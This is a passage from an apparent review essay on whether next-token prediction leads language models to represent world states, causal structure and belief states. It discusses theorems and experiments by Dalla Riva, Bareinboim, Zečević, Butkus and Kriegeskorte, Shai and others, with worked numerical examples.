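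Yildirim and Paul's trade-off is plausible but informal. They don't specify how much a given distinction helps a network, or how many resources the network would use to keep it.

### What a merger costs

A month after his theory of perception, Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, put numbers on the first half of that trade-off. He considers a finite set of world states and an encoding p, which assigns each state an internal code. States with the same code are merged, and the predictor then makes the best prediction it can from the code and the context. He proved that its average loss is:

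L(p) = H(Y | C, W) + E_c [ Σₓ πₓ · JSₓ(c) ]

The first term is the uncertainty about the next token Y that remains given both the context C and the world state W. No encoding can reduce it. The second term is the extra loss caused by merging. Here x runs over the codes, πₓ is the probability that the world is in one of the states with code x, and E_c is an average over contexts. JSₓ(c) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the merged states' next-token distributions differ. It equals the entropy of the average of those distributions minus the average of their entropies.

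In the street example, the next word has an entropy of 0.469 bits in every state, because its probabilities are split 90:10. Merging rain and sprinkler adds no loss, because "wet" has a probability of 0.9 in both. Merging all three states gives "wet" an average probability of 0.633. That prediction has an entropy of 0.948 bits, so the extra loss is 0.948 − 0.469, or about 0.48 bits.

Now suppose that 1% of contexts ask about the sky instead. People describe it as "cloudy" with probability 0.9 in the rain and 0.1 in the other two states. Merging rain and sprinkler gives "cloudy" an average probability of 0.5, which raises the entropy from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. This increase of 0.531 bits applies to 1% of contexts and two of the three states, so the average extra loss is 0.531 × 0.01 × 2/3, or about 0.0035 bits.

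| Encoding | Information stored (bits) | Extra loss, street only (bits) | Extra loss, 1% sky (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rain / sprinkler / dry | 1.585 | 0 | 0 |
| rain + sprinkler / dry | 0.918 | 0 | 0.0035 |
| rain / sprinkler + dry | 0.918 | 0.354 | 0.350 |
| all three merged | 0 | 0.479 | 0.479 |

Under Dalla Riva's theorem, merging states adds no loss if and only if every pair of merged states leads to the same next-token distribution in essentially every training context. If the contexts distinguish all the states, only a fully veridical encoding achieves zero extra loss. The theorem therefore also supports part of the recovery view, since prediction pushes a network to represent the true states as far as the text distinguishes them.

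The condition penalises a network for merging states that differ in their text, but not for keeping equivalent states apart. The first two encodings in the table therefore both have zero extra loss when the text is only about the street. To choose between them, Dalla Riva adds a preference for simpler encodings, meaning those whose codes store less information. He proved that the simplest encoding with zero extra loss merges all the equivalent states and no others. In this example, it stores 0.918 bits instead of 1.585.

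Two networks that both reach this simplest optimum on the same kind of text therefore merge exactly the same states. Dalla Riva believes this settles the disagreement between Huh and colleagues and Gröger and colleagues, because his theorem implies agreement about which states are distinct but not about how far apart they lie. That claim is too strong, because a list of distinct states doesn't determine which of them are close neighbours, and the agreement that Gröger and colleagues found was about neighbours. Dalla Riva derives agreement about distances only in a much simpler, linear setting.

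### How rare distinctions disappear

Exact equivalence may be rare, but the simplicity preference can also remove distinctions that do help prediction a little. Suppose a network pays a price of β bits of loss for each bit of information that its codes store. Dalla Riva proved that splitting a group of merged states into two parts, A and B, is worthwhile exactly when

E_c [ JS(A, B) ] > β · h(λ)

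Here λ is A's share of the group's probability, and h(λ) is the information needed to say which part the world is in. Rain and sprinkler are equally likely, so telling them apart takes one bit. The benefit is 0.531 bits in 1% of contexts, or 0.0053 bits on average, so the network should merge them at any penalty per bit above 0.0053. It should distinguish a wetted street from a dry one at any penalty up to about 0.52, roughly a hundred times higher.

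So a rare distinction is easily lost if storing information carries a noticeable penalty. Nobody knows what penalty, if any, ordinary training imposes, and Dalla Riva states that gradient descent does not minimise this formula. A small average increase in loss across all text may also be misleading about how hard a distinction is to learn. When a sentence about the sky appears, the merger adds an average of 0.354 bits to the loss on that sentence, and the resulting adjustment to the weights is as large as it would be if such sentences were common. In a trillion tokens of training text, a kind of context that makes up 1% of the text will appear billions of times. A large network with spare capacity might learn the distinction easily, while a small network, or one trained on much less text, might not.

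If no training context mentions the sky, merging rain and sprinkler does not raise the training loss, and it does harm only when someone later asks about the sky. Dalla Riva proved that in such a case two predictors can have the same optimal training loss but give different answers to the new question. Given a wet street, one network that had merged rain and sprinkler might predict a cloudy sky and another a clear one, though both fit the training text equally well.

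The theorem also doesn't show that networks learn *causal* abstractions, because it is about states and predictions, and a causal abstraction must also give the right results of interventions. If someone shuts off the water supply to a street, the street will dry if a sprinkler was wetting it but stay wet if it was raining. A model with the single state "something is wetting the street" can't predict which will happen, for the same reason that total cholesterol can't predict heart disease. If the training text often describes people shutting off the water and what happened next, a good predictor will distinguish rain from the sprinkler. If it doesn't, prediction may produce an abstraction that isn't causal. A partial model can still give correct causal answers if the distinctions it omits don't affect them, but whether a partial model counts as false is a separate question.

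### Prompts and further training

Language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Dalla Riva argues that this can't give a network distinctions it lacks. If the network produces the same output for two states whatever the prompt, no prompt can make it distinguish them.

That is true by definition. Dalla Riva counts a distinction as available to a network if the network makes it under at least one possible prompt, including long prompts full of explanations and examples. So a network that could learn about sprinklers from a two-page introduction would already count as having the distinction. The result only rules out a prompt changing the network's weights. It doesn't show that a network is unable to learn something from a prompt that it never learned from its training text.

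Dalla Riva's claims about post-training have more substance. Some distinctions that matter a great deal to users, such as whether a proof is valid or a program correct, have only a weak effect on the next token in ordinary text, but post-training can add tasks that depend on them. Dalla Riva models the result as a mixture, with a share α of new tasks and 1 − α of the original text, and proves that a distinction becomes worth keeping once α passes a threshold. In the street example, if each stored bit had to reduce the loss by at least 0.05 bits to be worth keeping, a network would keep rain and sprinkler apart only if more than about 9.4% of contexts were about the sky, which developers could arrange by adding sentences about it.

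He also proved that such a mixture can add to the distinctions that matter but can't remove any. A network may still forget during post-training, because the result requires some of the original text to stay in the mixture. If developers stop using that text altogether, the old distinctions may no longer matter. Even when some of it remains, the new tasks reduce its share, and with it the average benefit of every distinction that only the old text supports. If storing information carries a penalty, some of those distinctions may no longer be worth keeping.

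### Brackets in small transformers

Dalla Riva tested these ideas on very small transformers trained on program code from the book *Practical Common Lisp*. Lisp uses many brackets, and each opening bracket needs a matching closing one, often much later in the program. Tracking which brackets are still open is a small example of tracking a hidden state.

In one experiment, the networks had to predict a final token that labelled a piece of code as balanced or unbalanced. Dalla Riva varied the share of training examples that included the label. On new code, the cross-entropy loss for the label fell from 25.6 when no examples had labels to 0.19 when all of them did. The loss was so high without labels because those networks had never seen a label in that position, so much of the fall may reflect learning to expect one. Dalla Riva also acknowledges that the labels give the networks the answer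 directly during training.

The other experiment had no labels. Dalla Riva varied the share of training code that contained brackets, and removed all the brackets from the rest. He then tested each network on new code, with the brackets either in place or shuffled among their positions, and measured how much higher the loss was on the shuffled version. The difference was −0.002 for networks that had never seen a bracket, 0.46 when a tenth of the code had brackets, and 0.78 when all of it did. A tenth of the exposure produced more than half of the effect, which suggests that even quite rare material can clearly affect what a small network learns.

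He also simulated competition between training recipes, in which recipes that produced better networks were more likely to survive into the next generation. The average share of labelled examples rose from 0.46 to 0.92, and in the other experiment the average share of code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations. This illustrates how developers' choices could favour distinctions that next-token prediction supports only weakly. The result concerns selection among recipes, not what happens inside one network during training.

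The experiment without labels shows that next-token prediction can teach a network to tell real code from shuffled code, but not that the network keeps track of open brackets. Shuffling also puts brackets where they look wrong locally, such as a closing bracket just before a function's name, and a network that had learned only which symbols tend to be neighbours would detect that. The results are therefore compatible with scepticism about world models.

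Neither experiment tests the most distinctive claim of the abstraction view, that networks discard distinctions that don't help them predict. The networks at the lower end had not discarded anything, since they had never seen the labels or the brackets. A proper test would show a network two kinds of input that are plainly different but have the same consequences for the text, and check whether its activations still differ. Dalla Riva checked his penalty formula on translations of Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*, treating the languages as the world states. As the penalty rose, languages merged in the predicted order for the *Commedia*, and with one exception for the *Manifesto*. But he calculated the best encoding directly from word statistics, without using a trained network.

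### From the best encoding to a trained network

The theorems describe the best possible encoding, and a network might not find it. Dalla Riva gives a condition under which a low enough loss on a finite sample guarantees that an encoding makes all the necessary distinctions. The amount of data required depends on the number of ways to group the states, which is about 5.2 × 10¹³ for only 20 states. He regards the bound as mainly conceptual. It also applies to a learner that compares encodings directly, whereas gradient descent adjusts weights.

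A more basic difference is that the encoding in the theorem takes the state of the world as its input, while a language model has only text. If nothing in the text so far reveals the weather, the best available prediction for "The street is" gives "wet" a probability of 0.633. By Dalla Riva's formula, this prediction has an extra loss of 0.48 bits, but no language model could avoid it, because the missing information isn't in the text. The formula also treats each context as equally common in every state of the world, whereas in practice people mention umbrellas more when it rains. A language model can use such clues to judge which state is likely. To apply the theory to real networks, Dalla Riva assumes that each state comes with a piece of text describing it. This removes the difficulty by leaving out the need to infer the state from indirect evidence, which is much of what a language model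 has to do.

He also needs to define which states a real network merges. He counts two states as merged if the network gives the same next-token probabilities for both in essentially every training context. A network with random weights gives slightly different outputs for almost any two texts, so this definition, taken literally, implies that it keeps every state distinct before it has learned anything. Under the theorem, merging then adds no loss, and all of the network's bad predictions are due to poor use of a perfect encoding. In practice, researchers have to treat small differences in output as no difference, and the number of states that a network merges depends on the threshold they choose.

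At the other extreme, a perfect predictor gives identical outputs for rain and sprinkler whenever the difference between them doesn't affect the text, so by this definition it has merged them. But it could still represent them differently in its activations and ignore the difference when it computes the next token. Dalla Riva accepts that activations are only indirect evidence about the encoding he has in mind. The activations matter a great deal to whether a network has a veridical model or an abstraction, and we can't tell from a perfect predictor's outputs whether it still represents rain and sprinkler differently.

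## The view that models learn correlations about causes and no causal model

Sceptics think a language model usually learns which words and events go together, including which ones people link with the word "causes", but contains nothing that corresponds to a mechanism one could intervene on. Such a model could represent rain and sprinklers differently and still have no way to work out what happens when someone shuts off the water.

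The best case for this view relies on a mathematical limit to what data can reveal, rather than on language models' mistakes, which newer models often stop making. Pearl (2018) described seven tasks as "beyond reach of associational learning systems". *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes his argument that a system remains at the level of seeing as long as it optimises some property of the observed data, however sophisticated that property is. Next-token loss is such a property, so lowering it would never take a network to the levels of doing and imagining.

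### Two worlds with the same records

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved this limit as a theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. One of their examples concerns a medical treatment. Suppose a hospital records only whether each patient took a drug and whether the patient recovered, and each of the four combinations accounts for a quarter of the patients.

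In one possible world, the drug does nothing. One coin toss decides whether a patient takes it, and a separate toss decides whether the patient recovers. In another possible world, there are four equally common kinds of patient:

| Kind | Recovers without the drug | Recovers with the drug | Takes the drug | Entry in the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | no | no | yes | drug, no recovery |
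| B | no | yes | no | no drug, no recovery |
| C | yes | yes | no | no drug, recovery |
| D | yes | yes | yes | drug, recovery |

The records look the same in both worlds. But if doctors give the drug to everyone, half of the patients recover in the first world and three quarters in the second. The difference comes from kind B patients, whom the drug would save but who never take it unless someone intervenes.

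In either world, a network trained on these records reaches the lowest possible loss by giving each combination a probability of 1/4. More records or a larger network wouldn't help it predict the effect of the drug, because both worlds produce the same distribution of records.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this problem is general, a result known as the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every causal model, there is another that produces the same observations but gives a different result for some intervention. Similarly, experiments almost never answer every counterfactual question. There are exceptions, such as models in which one variable copies another, but the probability of drawing an exception at random from all possible causal models is zero.

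The theorem is about what follows from data alone, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it doesn't make causal inference impossible. A researcher who knows that no hidden trait affects both who takes the drug and who recovers can rule out the second world and conclude from the records that the drug is useless. But that knowledge can't come from the records themselves, and sceptics see no way for next-token prediction to provide it.

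### Causal parrots

Language models answer many causal questions correctly, and anyone who doubts that they have a causal model has to explain how. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation, using the example of altitude and temperature. A person can learn that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places and analysing the numbers, or by reading it on Wikipedia. Someone else has done the physics behind the Wikipedia sentence, and a network can learn that sentence as it learns any other sequence of words.

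They make this precise with the correlation between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel prizes it wins. Wealth plausibly causes both. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate with probability 1/2 and, independently, wins many prizes with probability 1/2, while a poor country does neither. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate then win many prizes, compared with a quarter of all countries. Making a randomly chosen country eat a lot of chocolate would leave its chance of winning many prizes at a quarter, but nobody could tell this from data on chocolate and prizes alone.

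A second causal model can have a single variable, W, whose value is the causal diagram of the first. The diagram has arrows from wealth to chocolate and to prizes, but none from chocolate to prizes, so anyone who observes W can see that chocolate has no effect on prizes. Zečević and colleagues call the second model a meta model of the first, because observations of it answer questions about interventions in the first. Written statements about causes are observations of this kind, so a system that learns only correlations can still learn correct causal answers.

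Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the fact was in the training text and giving it as the answer lowers the training loss. They conclude that the models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data" and cannot be causal. They acknowledge that proving the conjecture would require tracing the relevant facts in the training text, which they considered hardly feasible, so they tested only how well the models answered.

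Their results are now mostly of historical interest. On 20 questions about causal chains, such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?", GPT-3 scored 45%, Luminous 50% and OPT 20%. On 36 questions about everyday physics, the models scored 61%, 11% and 19%. GPT-4, which they added later, correctly answered every question about causal chains and 92% of those about physics. They suspected that the questions were in its training data, because an earlier version of their paper was online. GPT-4 still did badly at reconstructing whole causal graphs.

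More recent models do well on comparable questions. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested 46 language models and 142 people on two-choice questions about everyday situations, where guessing would score 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, while people averaged 71%.

Studdiford and Lupyan found signs that models use a rather shallow method to reach their answers, which a high score alone wouldn't show. When Ali turns on the stove with the soup on it, people and models both correctly say that the soup gets warmer, but when the soup is on the table, both often fail to say that it gets colder. The researchers then looked for neurons that respond to specific content, such as soup, and neurons that respond to the abstract structure of the situation. By disturbing each group, they found that the content-sensitive neurons were mainly responsible for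 the models' resemblance to people.

This supports the sceptics' description of language models, but it makes the contrast with human reasoning much less sharp. It is also weaker evidence about the best models, whose answers were less like people's. A model that is right 90% of the time may work differently from one that makes human-like errors.

### Does repetition explain the right answers?

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, came closer to testing the parrot conjecture by using language models whose training text is public. They counted how often the text stated various causal relations and found that the models were more accurate on relations stated more often. The training text of one model, OLMo, contains "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and the reverse claim 99 times.

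Models might find common causal relations easier for reasons other than frequency, so Feng and colleagues also invented 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted statements of each relation into documents up to 1,000 times and trained OLMo further on those documents. OLMo's accuracy rose with the number of mentions. When they added statements of the reverse relations, its confidence in the original ones fell.

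A model that only repeated what it had read would behave this way, but so would a sensible reader. The only way to learn whether blaonge causes goloneke is to be told, and contradictory reports should make anyone less confident. The experiment shows that language models learn about causes from testimony, but it does not show that they cannot learn about them in other ways.

Another result from Feng and colleagues is harder to explain as recitation. They asked about causal relations that hold only in some circumstances. Rain, for example, causes flooding when it is heavy and the drains are poor, but not when it is light and the drains are good. On one set of questions, GPT-4o affirmed 69% of the relations without context, 92% in favourable circumstances and 27% in unfavourable ones. If it had just repeated a stored sentence, the circumstances would have made no difference. It may still have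 relied on associations between the circumstances and the outcome, so this is not yet evidence of a causal model.

### Learning from reports of experiments

Pearl himself has partly changed his mind. When Mackenzie (2023) asked him about ChatGPT in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl said he had overlooked the possibility that training text would contain causal information. He said the restrictions of his hierarchy "do not hold anymore" because text can include information from its two higher levels.

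Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. After some prompting, it had correctly explained that a prisoner facing two riflemen would have died even if one of them had held his fire. But Pearl expected it to need prompting again from scratch for a problem with the same structure, such as one about inoculations. His objection had changed from what the data could reveal to whether the network could generalise.

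Much of what people write describes interventions and their results. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who reads the paper instead of running the experiment. A language model learns passively, without choosing what to try, but its training text includes accounts of clinical trials, failed recipes and bug fixes.

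Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested whether a network can get from such reports to a causal model. They used systems of four numerical variables, in which each variable can depend on the ones before it:

Vⱼ = Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹤ⱼ₎ wᵢⱼVᵢ

Uⱼ is random noise, wⱼⱼ is a constant, and wᵢⱼ is the effect of Vᵢ on Vⱼ. Each of the ten weights is −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3¹⁰ (59,049) possible systems, each with its own four-letter code.

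A transformer learned to predict the next token in two kinds of text about these systems. Each data string contained a system's code, the chosen values to which up to two variables were set, and the resulting values of all four variables, including the noise. Each inference string contained a counterfactual question about a system and the correct answer, given as a mean and standard deviation for each variable.

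Answering such a question takes several steps. Suppose V₂ = V₁ + U₂, and someone observes V₁ = 1.0 and V₂ = 1.3. The noise U₂ must have been 0.3, so if V₁ had been 3.0, V₂ would have been 3.3. With four variables, some of them unobserved, the calculation is longer but follows the same pattern.

For 1,000 of the systems, the training text contained data strings but no inference strings, so the network could not have memorised any counterfactual answers about them. Its predicted means for these systems were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.017 for systems with both kinds of string. A baseline that gave the same average answer to every question was off by 2.237. Since the strings gave numbers to one decimal place, the network's predictions were usually right to the last digit. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that the network had derived each system's structure from the data strings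 and combined it with an inference method learned from other systems.

They also trained linear probes to predict a system's weights from the network's activations just after it had read the system's code. In the first layer, the probes did no better than chance, which was one in three. In deeper layers, the best probe for one of the constants was right essentially every time, while the best probes for the other nine weights were right 50% to 77% of the time. Because the network's answers were almost perfect, it must have either represented the rest of the information in a form these probes couldn't detect or computed it later in the string.

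Finally, Butkus and Kriegeskorte edited the activations so that the probe read the effect of V₁ on V₂ as 1 instead of 0. The network's answers changed to those that would be correct for a system with that effect. This suggests that the network uses the representation, but they showed only one example. It's also not obvious why the edit worked so well, since they made it in the third layer, where the probe for that weight was right only 40% of the time.

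The results on held-out systems are the stronger evidence, because they show that a network trained only to predict tokens can do more than repeat causal facts. They don't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the data strings described interventions. Interventions usually don't settle every counterfactual question, but the inference strings supplied the missing information by giving the network correct counterfactual answers for tens of thousands of other systems, all built from the same kind of equation.

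The training conditions were also very favourable. Over training, the network saw about 3,000 data strings for each system, all with interventions clearly marked. People who write about the world rarely repeat an experiment so often or separate what they did so clearly from what they only observed.

### Learning how to find causes

A network might also learn how to investigate an unfamiliar system. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to imitate an expert working with systems of five variables, A to E. The expert first intervened on each variable in turn to see what changed, then chose the intervention that would raise a target variable the most. In the training examples, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network choose its own interventions in new systems where E depended mainly on D.

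The network achieved close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's method better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. It had therefore learned a way to find and use causal links that also worked for a link it had never seen. But it had to run its own experiments, because observing a new system was not enough.

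Explanations helped when the training data were ambiguous. In one experiment, the object that earned a reward always stood out in shape, colour and texture, so the rewards did not show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when the researchers separated the features. Language models read many explanations, which may supply some of the outside knowledge that the causal hierarchy theorem requires.

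Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-token prediction. The prompt contained four examples of experiments to find which feature of some objects mattered, and the answer was always one of the same two features. Chinchilla could then solve a case in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. This is some evidence against Pearl's claim that such models won't generalise to a new problem with the same structure. The evidence is limited because the researchers had picked examples that worked well for the first two features, and Chinchilla only had to choose between options.

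### Variation and order in text

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that ordinary pretraining already resembles experimentation. To find out which switch controls a light, one can flip a single switch and leave the others alone. If the light changes, that switch makes a difference. According to Pietsch, a network learns in a similar way which differences in wording change the next token, because its training text contains many contexts that differ in some words and share others. He takes developers' practice of gathering text from many fields and deleting duplicate passages as a sign that variety matters more than repetition.

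Feng and colleagues' results suggest that repetition matters too, at least for isolated facts. A more serious difficulty is that the cases compared must agree in everything else that might be relevant, a condition Pietsch himself regards as crucial. In the hospital's records, patients who took the drug recovered exactly as often as those who didn't, so the comparison suggests that the drug makes no difference. In the second world that's wrong, because the two groups contain different kinds of patient and the kinds aren't recorded. More variation in the records would reveal this only if some of it came from doctors who gave the drug to patients who wouldn't otherwise have taken it.

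A word can also make a difference to the next word without standing for anything that makes a difference in the world. Pietsch accepts that the structure a network finds in text represents the world only if the training text is well chosen.

Some recent theorems support a more optimistic view because they deal with time-ordered sequences. *Models with a Cause* proves that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from such sequences under standard causal assumptions. Math and Lienhart (2026), in *Your autoregressive model already reveals the causal graph*, proved that lowering the cross-entropy loss also lowers an upper bound on the error in identifying causes, and applied their method to vehicle diagnostic logs. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) reports that causal graphs extracted from transformers trained on time series become more accurate as the data grow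 in volume and variety. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, propose a causal interpretation of attention in networks trained on games.

Time order helps identify causes because an effect can't come before its cause. Assumptions are still needed, since an unrecorded event can cause two recorded ones, one after the other. In a vehicle's log, each token is an event, and the tokens appear in the order the events happened. But prose can put the effect first, as in "The glass broke because Ali dropped it", and the writer's choice of how to tell the story is one of the causes of the words.

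### Where the objection still holds

How far the sceptical view holds depends on what the text describes. It holds almost completely for text that only reports what people happened to see, such as the hospital's records or the log of the room with two bulbs. Learning to predict such text isn't enough to determine which of several causal models is right. If a network trained on it learns the right one, the reason is either a helpful bias in its design or training, or luck.

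When text states causes outright, a network can answer correctly by repeating it, but its answers are then only as accurate as its sources. If every doctor in the second world wrote that the drug was useless, a network that predicted their writing perfectly would repeat the mistake.

Learning to predict text can produce a causal model if the text reports enough interventions and their results. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network is a small, artificial counterexample to the claim that prediction can never do this.

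Large language models learn from all these kinds of text, so we can't tell from a correct answer about smoking and cancer whether the model worked it out or read it. Researchers could test this by removing every statement of a causal relation from the training text, keeping the reports of what happened when people intervened, and then asking the model about the relation. Butkus and Kriegeskorte did something close to this by withholding the counterfactual answers for some of their systems. Without a similar experiment on ordinary text, recitation is still a plausible explanation for answers that people have written down thousands of times, though less so for answers that depend on unfamiliar circumstances.

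## Whether models keep more than the next token requires

The three views differ on how much a good predictor represents beyond what it needs to predict the next token. Researchers can test this in small artificial worlds, where they can calculate exactly what an ideal predictor needs at each step.

### Causal states and belief states

Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of research on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, describes what such a predictor needs. It puts two histories, x and x′, in the same group if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

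P(future | x) = P(future | x′)

Each group is a causal state. The name is a little misleading because the definition involves prediction, not interventions. An ideal predictor need not record which history in a group occurred, but it will eventually make worse predictions if it merges two groups.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the theory with a process that writes 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. The paper describes the process as a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves between hidden states and emits a token with each move. State S₀ emits 0 and leads to S₁, which emits 1 and leads to Sᵣ. Sᵣ emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads back to S₀.

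Someone who knows these rules but starts reading in the middle doesn't know which state the machine is in. The best they can do is hold a belief state, a list η of the probabilities of the three states, and update it with each token x:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the machine, starting in one state, emits x and moves to a given next state. The 1 in the denominator is a column of ones. Multiplying ηT⁽ˣ⁾ by it adds up the entries, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

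Suppose the reader starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees a 1. S₀ can't have produced it. S₁ always emits 1 and Sᵣ does so half the time, so S₁ is twice as likely to be the source. Since S₁ leads to Sᵣ and Sᵣ leads to S₀, the machine is now in Sᵣ with probability 2/3 and in S₀ with probability 1/3. The next two tokens are 0 and 1:

| Text so far | Belief (S₀, S₁, Sᵣ) | Next token is 0 | Token after that is 0 |
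| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 101 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Three of these rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. The table also shows why prediction can take more states than generation. The machine has three states, but a reader can pass through seven belief states, four of which occur only while the reader is working out which state the machine is in. In some other processes, the reader never becomes certain, and the number of belief states is infinite.

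Different machines can also produce the same text. A machine that repeatedly tosses one fair coin produces sequences with the same statistics as a machine that alternates between two fair coins. An ideal predictor needs only one state for either, and no amount of text would reveal which machine produced it. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate any given process, and Shai and colleagues expect a network to represent beliefs about the states of the smallest one. Even a network that did this perfectly would represent the simplest machine that could have produced its text, which might differ from the machine that actually produced it.

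### Belief states in transformers

Even proponents of the abstraction view accept that training rewards a network for keeping differences between contexts that affect only tokens after the next one. Suppose a recurrent network, which carries forward only a summary of what it has read, treats having read "10" the same as having read nothing, because the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases. If that token is 1, the network will then give 0 a probability of 2/3, when the correct probability is 1/2. To reach the lowest possible loss, it must therefore preserve every difference that could matter later. The argument is weaker for a transformer, which can look back at earlier tokens through attention. Shai and colleagues conjectured that a well-trained transformer would still have the belief state somewhere in its layers at each position.

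Researchers trained four-layer transformers on the output of small hidden Markov models, then fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states. It stays in its current state 90% of the time, and the token it emits matches its new state 85% of the time. No token identifies the state with certainty, so each one shifts the probabilities. Plotted in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state, the belief states form a fractal. The linear map recovered the same fractal from the final layer's activations. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and the map still worked on the 80% of inputs left out of the fit. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a blob at the centre of the triangle.

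To test whether a network keeps more than the next token requires, Shai and colleagues used a second process, which writes two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. It has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token distribution. Mess3 is unsuitable for this test because different beliefs about its hidden state always give different next-token predictions. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of the 36 belief states. Distances between the correct belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in these distances, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%.

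This information was spread across the network's layers, and the linear map worked only when the researchers joined the activations of all of them. It failed on the final layer, where a network needs little beyond the next-token prediction. Joining the layers gives the map several times as many inputs to fit, so the checks with held-out and shuffled data matter more here, but Shai and colleagues describe them only for Mess3. They also did not intervene on the activations to check whether the network uses the belief states. A hand-built transformer predicts this process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so prediction doesn't require the linear form, though training tends to produce it.

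According to *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), Piotrowski and colleagues later proposed and tested an account of how attention carries out the updates, and Riechers and colleagues found belief states in recurrent networks and for a broader class of processes. Ordinary text is a much harder case because its belief states would need far more dimensions than a network's activations have. The network would have to compress them, and Shai and colleagues leave open what it would lose.

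### Mixtures of sources

A network trained on the internet also has to work out what kind of source it is reading. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, treat this and the tracking of hidden states as examples of one idea. A perfect predictor's summary s of the tokens so far must be a predictive sufficient statistic:

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(xₙ₊₁ | s(x₁, …, xₙ))

For a hidden Markov model, the belief state is such a summary. For tokens drawn independently from one of several possible sources h, it is enough to know how probable each source is, given the text:

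p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = Σₕ p(xₙ₊₁ | h) · p(h | x₁, …, xₙ)

Suppose a sequence comes from one of two sources, equally likely at the start. One writes 1 with probability 0.9, and the other writes 0 with probability 0.9. After 1, 1, 0, the odds are nine to one in favour of the first source, so the next token is 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The order of the three tokens doesn't affect this prediction, so a predictor can discard it.

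This definition covers only the next token. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, stresses that a summary can be sufficient for predicting the next token but not all the tokens after it. For example, if a coin's bias is equally likely to take any value, the next toss has a 1/2 probability of heads after either one head in two tosses or five in ten. But another head would raise that probability to 0.60 in the first case and only to 0.54 in the second. A summary that recorded only "1/2" would omit how much evidence that probability was based on.

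Zhang, Li and Griffiths trained three-layer transformers on all these kinds of data. In one experiment, each sequence consisted of numbers from a bell curve with its own unknown centre and spread. They note that a network can do well on this task by predicting the average of the numbers so far. Probes recovered the average, but also information about the spread, most accurately when the probe had an extra layer. The probes still worked on sequences from bell curves centred much further out than those in training. A probe applied after the tenth number recovered that number perfectly but the other nine only roughly, so the network had not simply stored the numbers.

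The result for the spread is modest evidence that networks can retain more than their task requires. Knowing the spread wouldn't improve the best guess at any later number either, but an activation vector with 128 entries has plenty of room for by-products.

In the published version of this work, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) extend it to large language models. A standard statistical method describes each document as a mixture of topics, and they found that language models' activations encode these mixtures in both natural and artificial text. This suggests that the theory applies beyond artificial data. But a document's topic helps to predict almost every word in it, so the finding doesn't show that the models keep information they don't need for the next token.

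### A walker on a grid

In the grid-walker study, a walker starts at the centre of a square grid and takes 20 steps, each one left, right, up or down. It must end at a set point, and every path that ends there is equally likely. The network receives sequences of up to eight moves, without coordinates, and learns to predict each move from those before it.

The walk has three versions. In the first, the walker has to return to its starting point. In the second, it has to finish four squares to the left or right of the start, so the walks are a mixture of two sources. In the third, it has to return to the start, but the four squares one and three steps to either side of the start are blocked.

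In every version, the walker's position and the number of steps it has taken are enough to predict everything it might do. The next step often requires less. In the walk without obstacles that returns to the start, the probability of each move is:

P(move) = ¼ (1 − Δu · u/τ)(1 − Δv · v/τ)

Here u is x + y, v is x − y, and τ is the number of steps left. Each move changes u by Δu and v by Δv, both of which are either +1 or −1. A walker two squares to the right of the start after four steps goes left with probability 0.32, right with probability 0.19, and up or down with probability 0.25 each.

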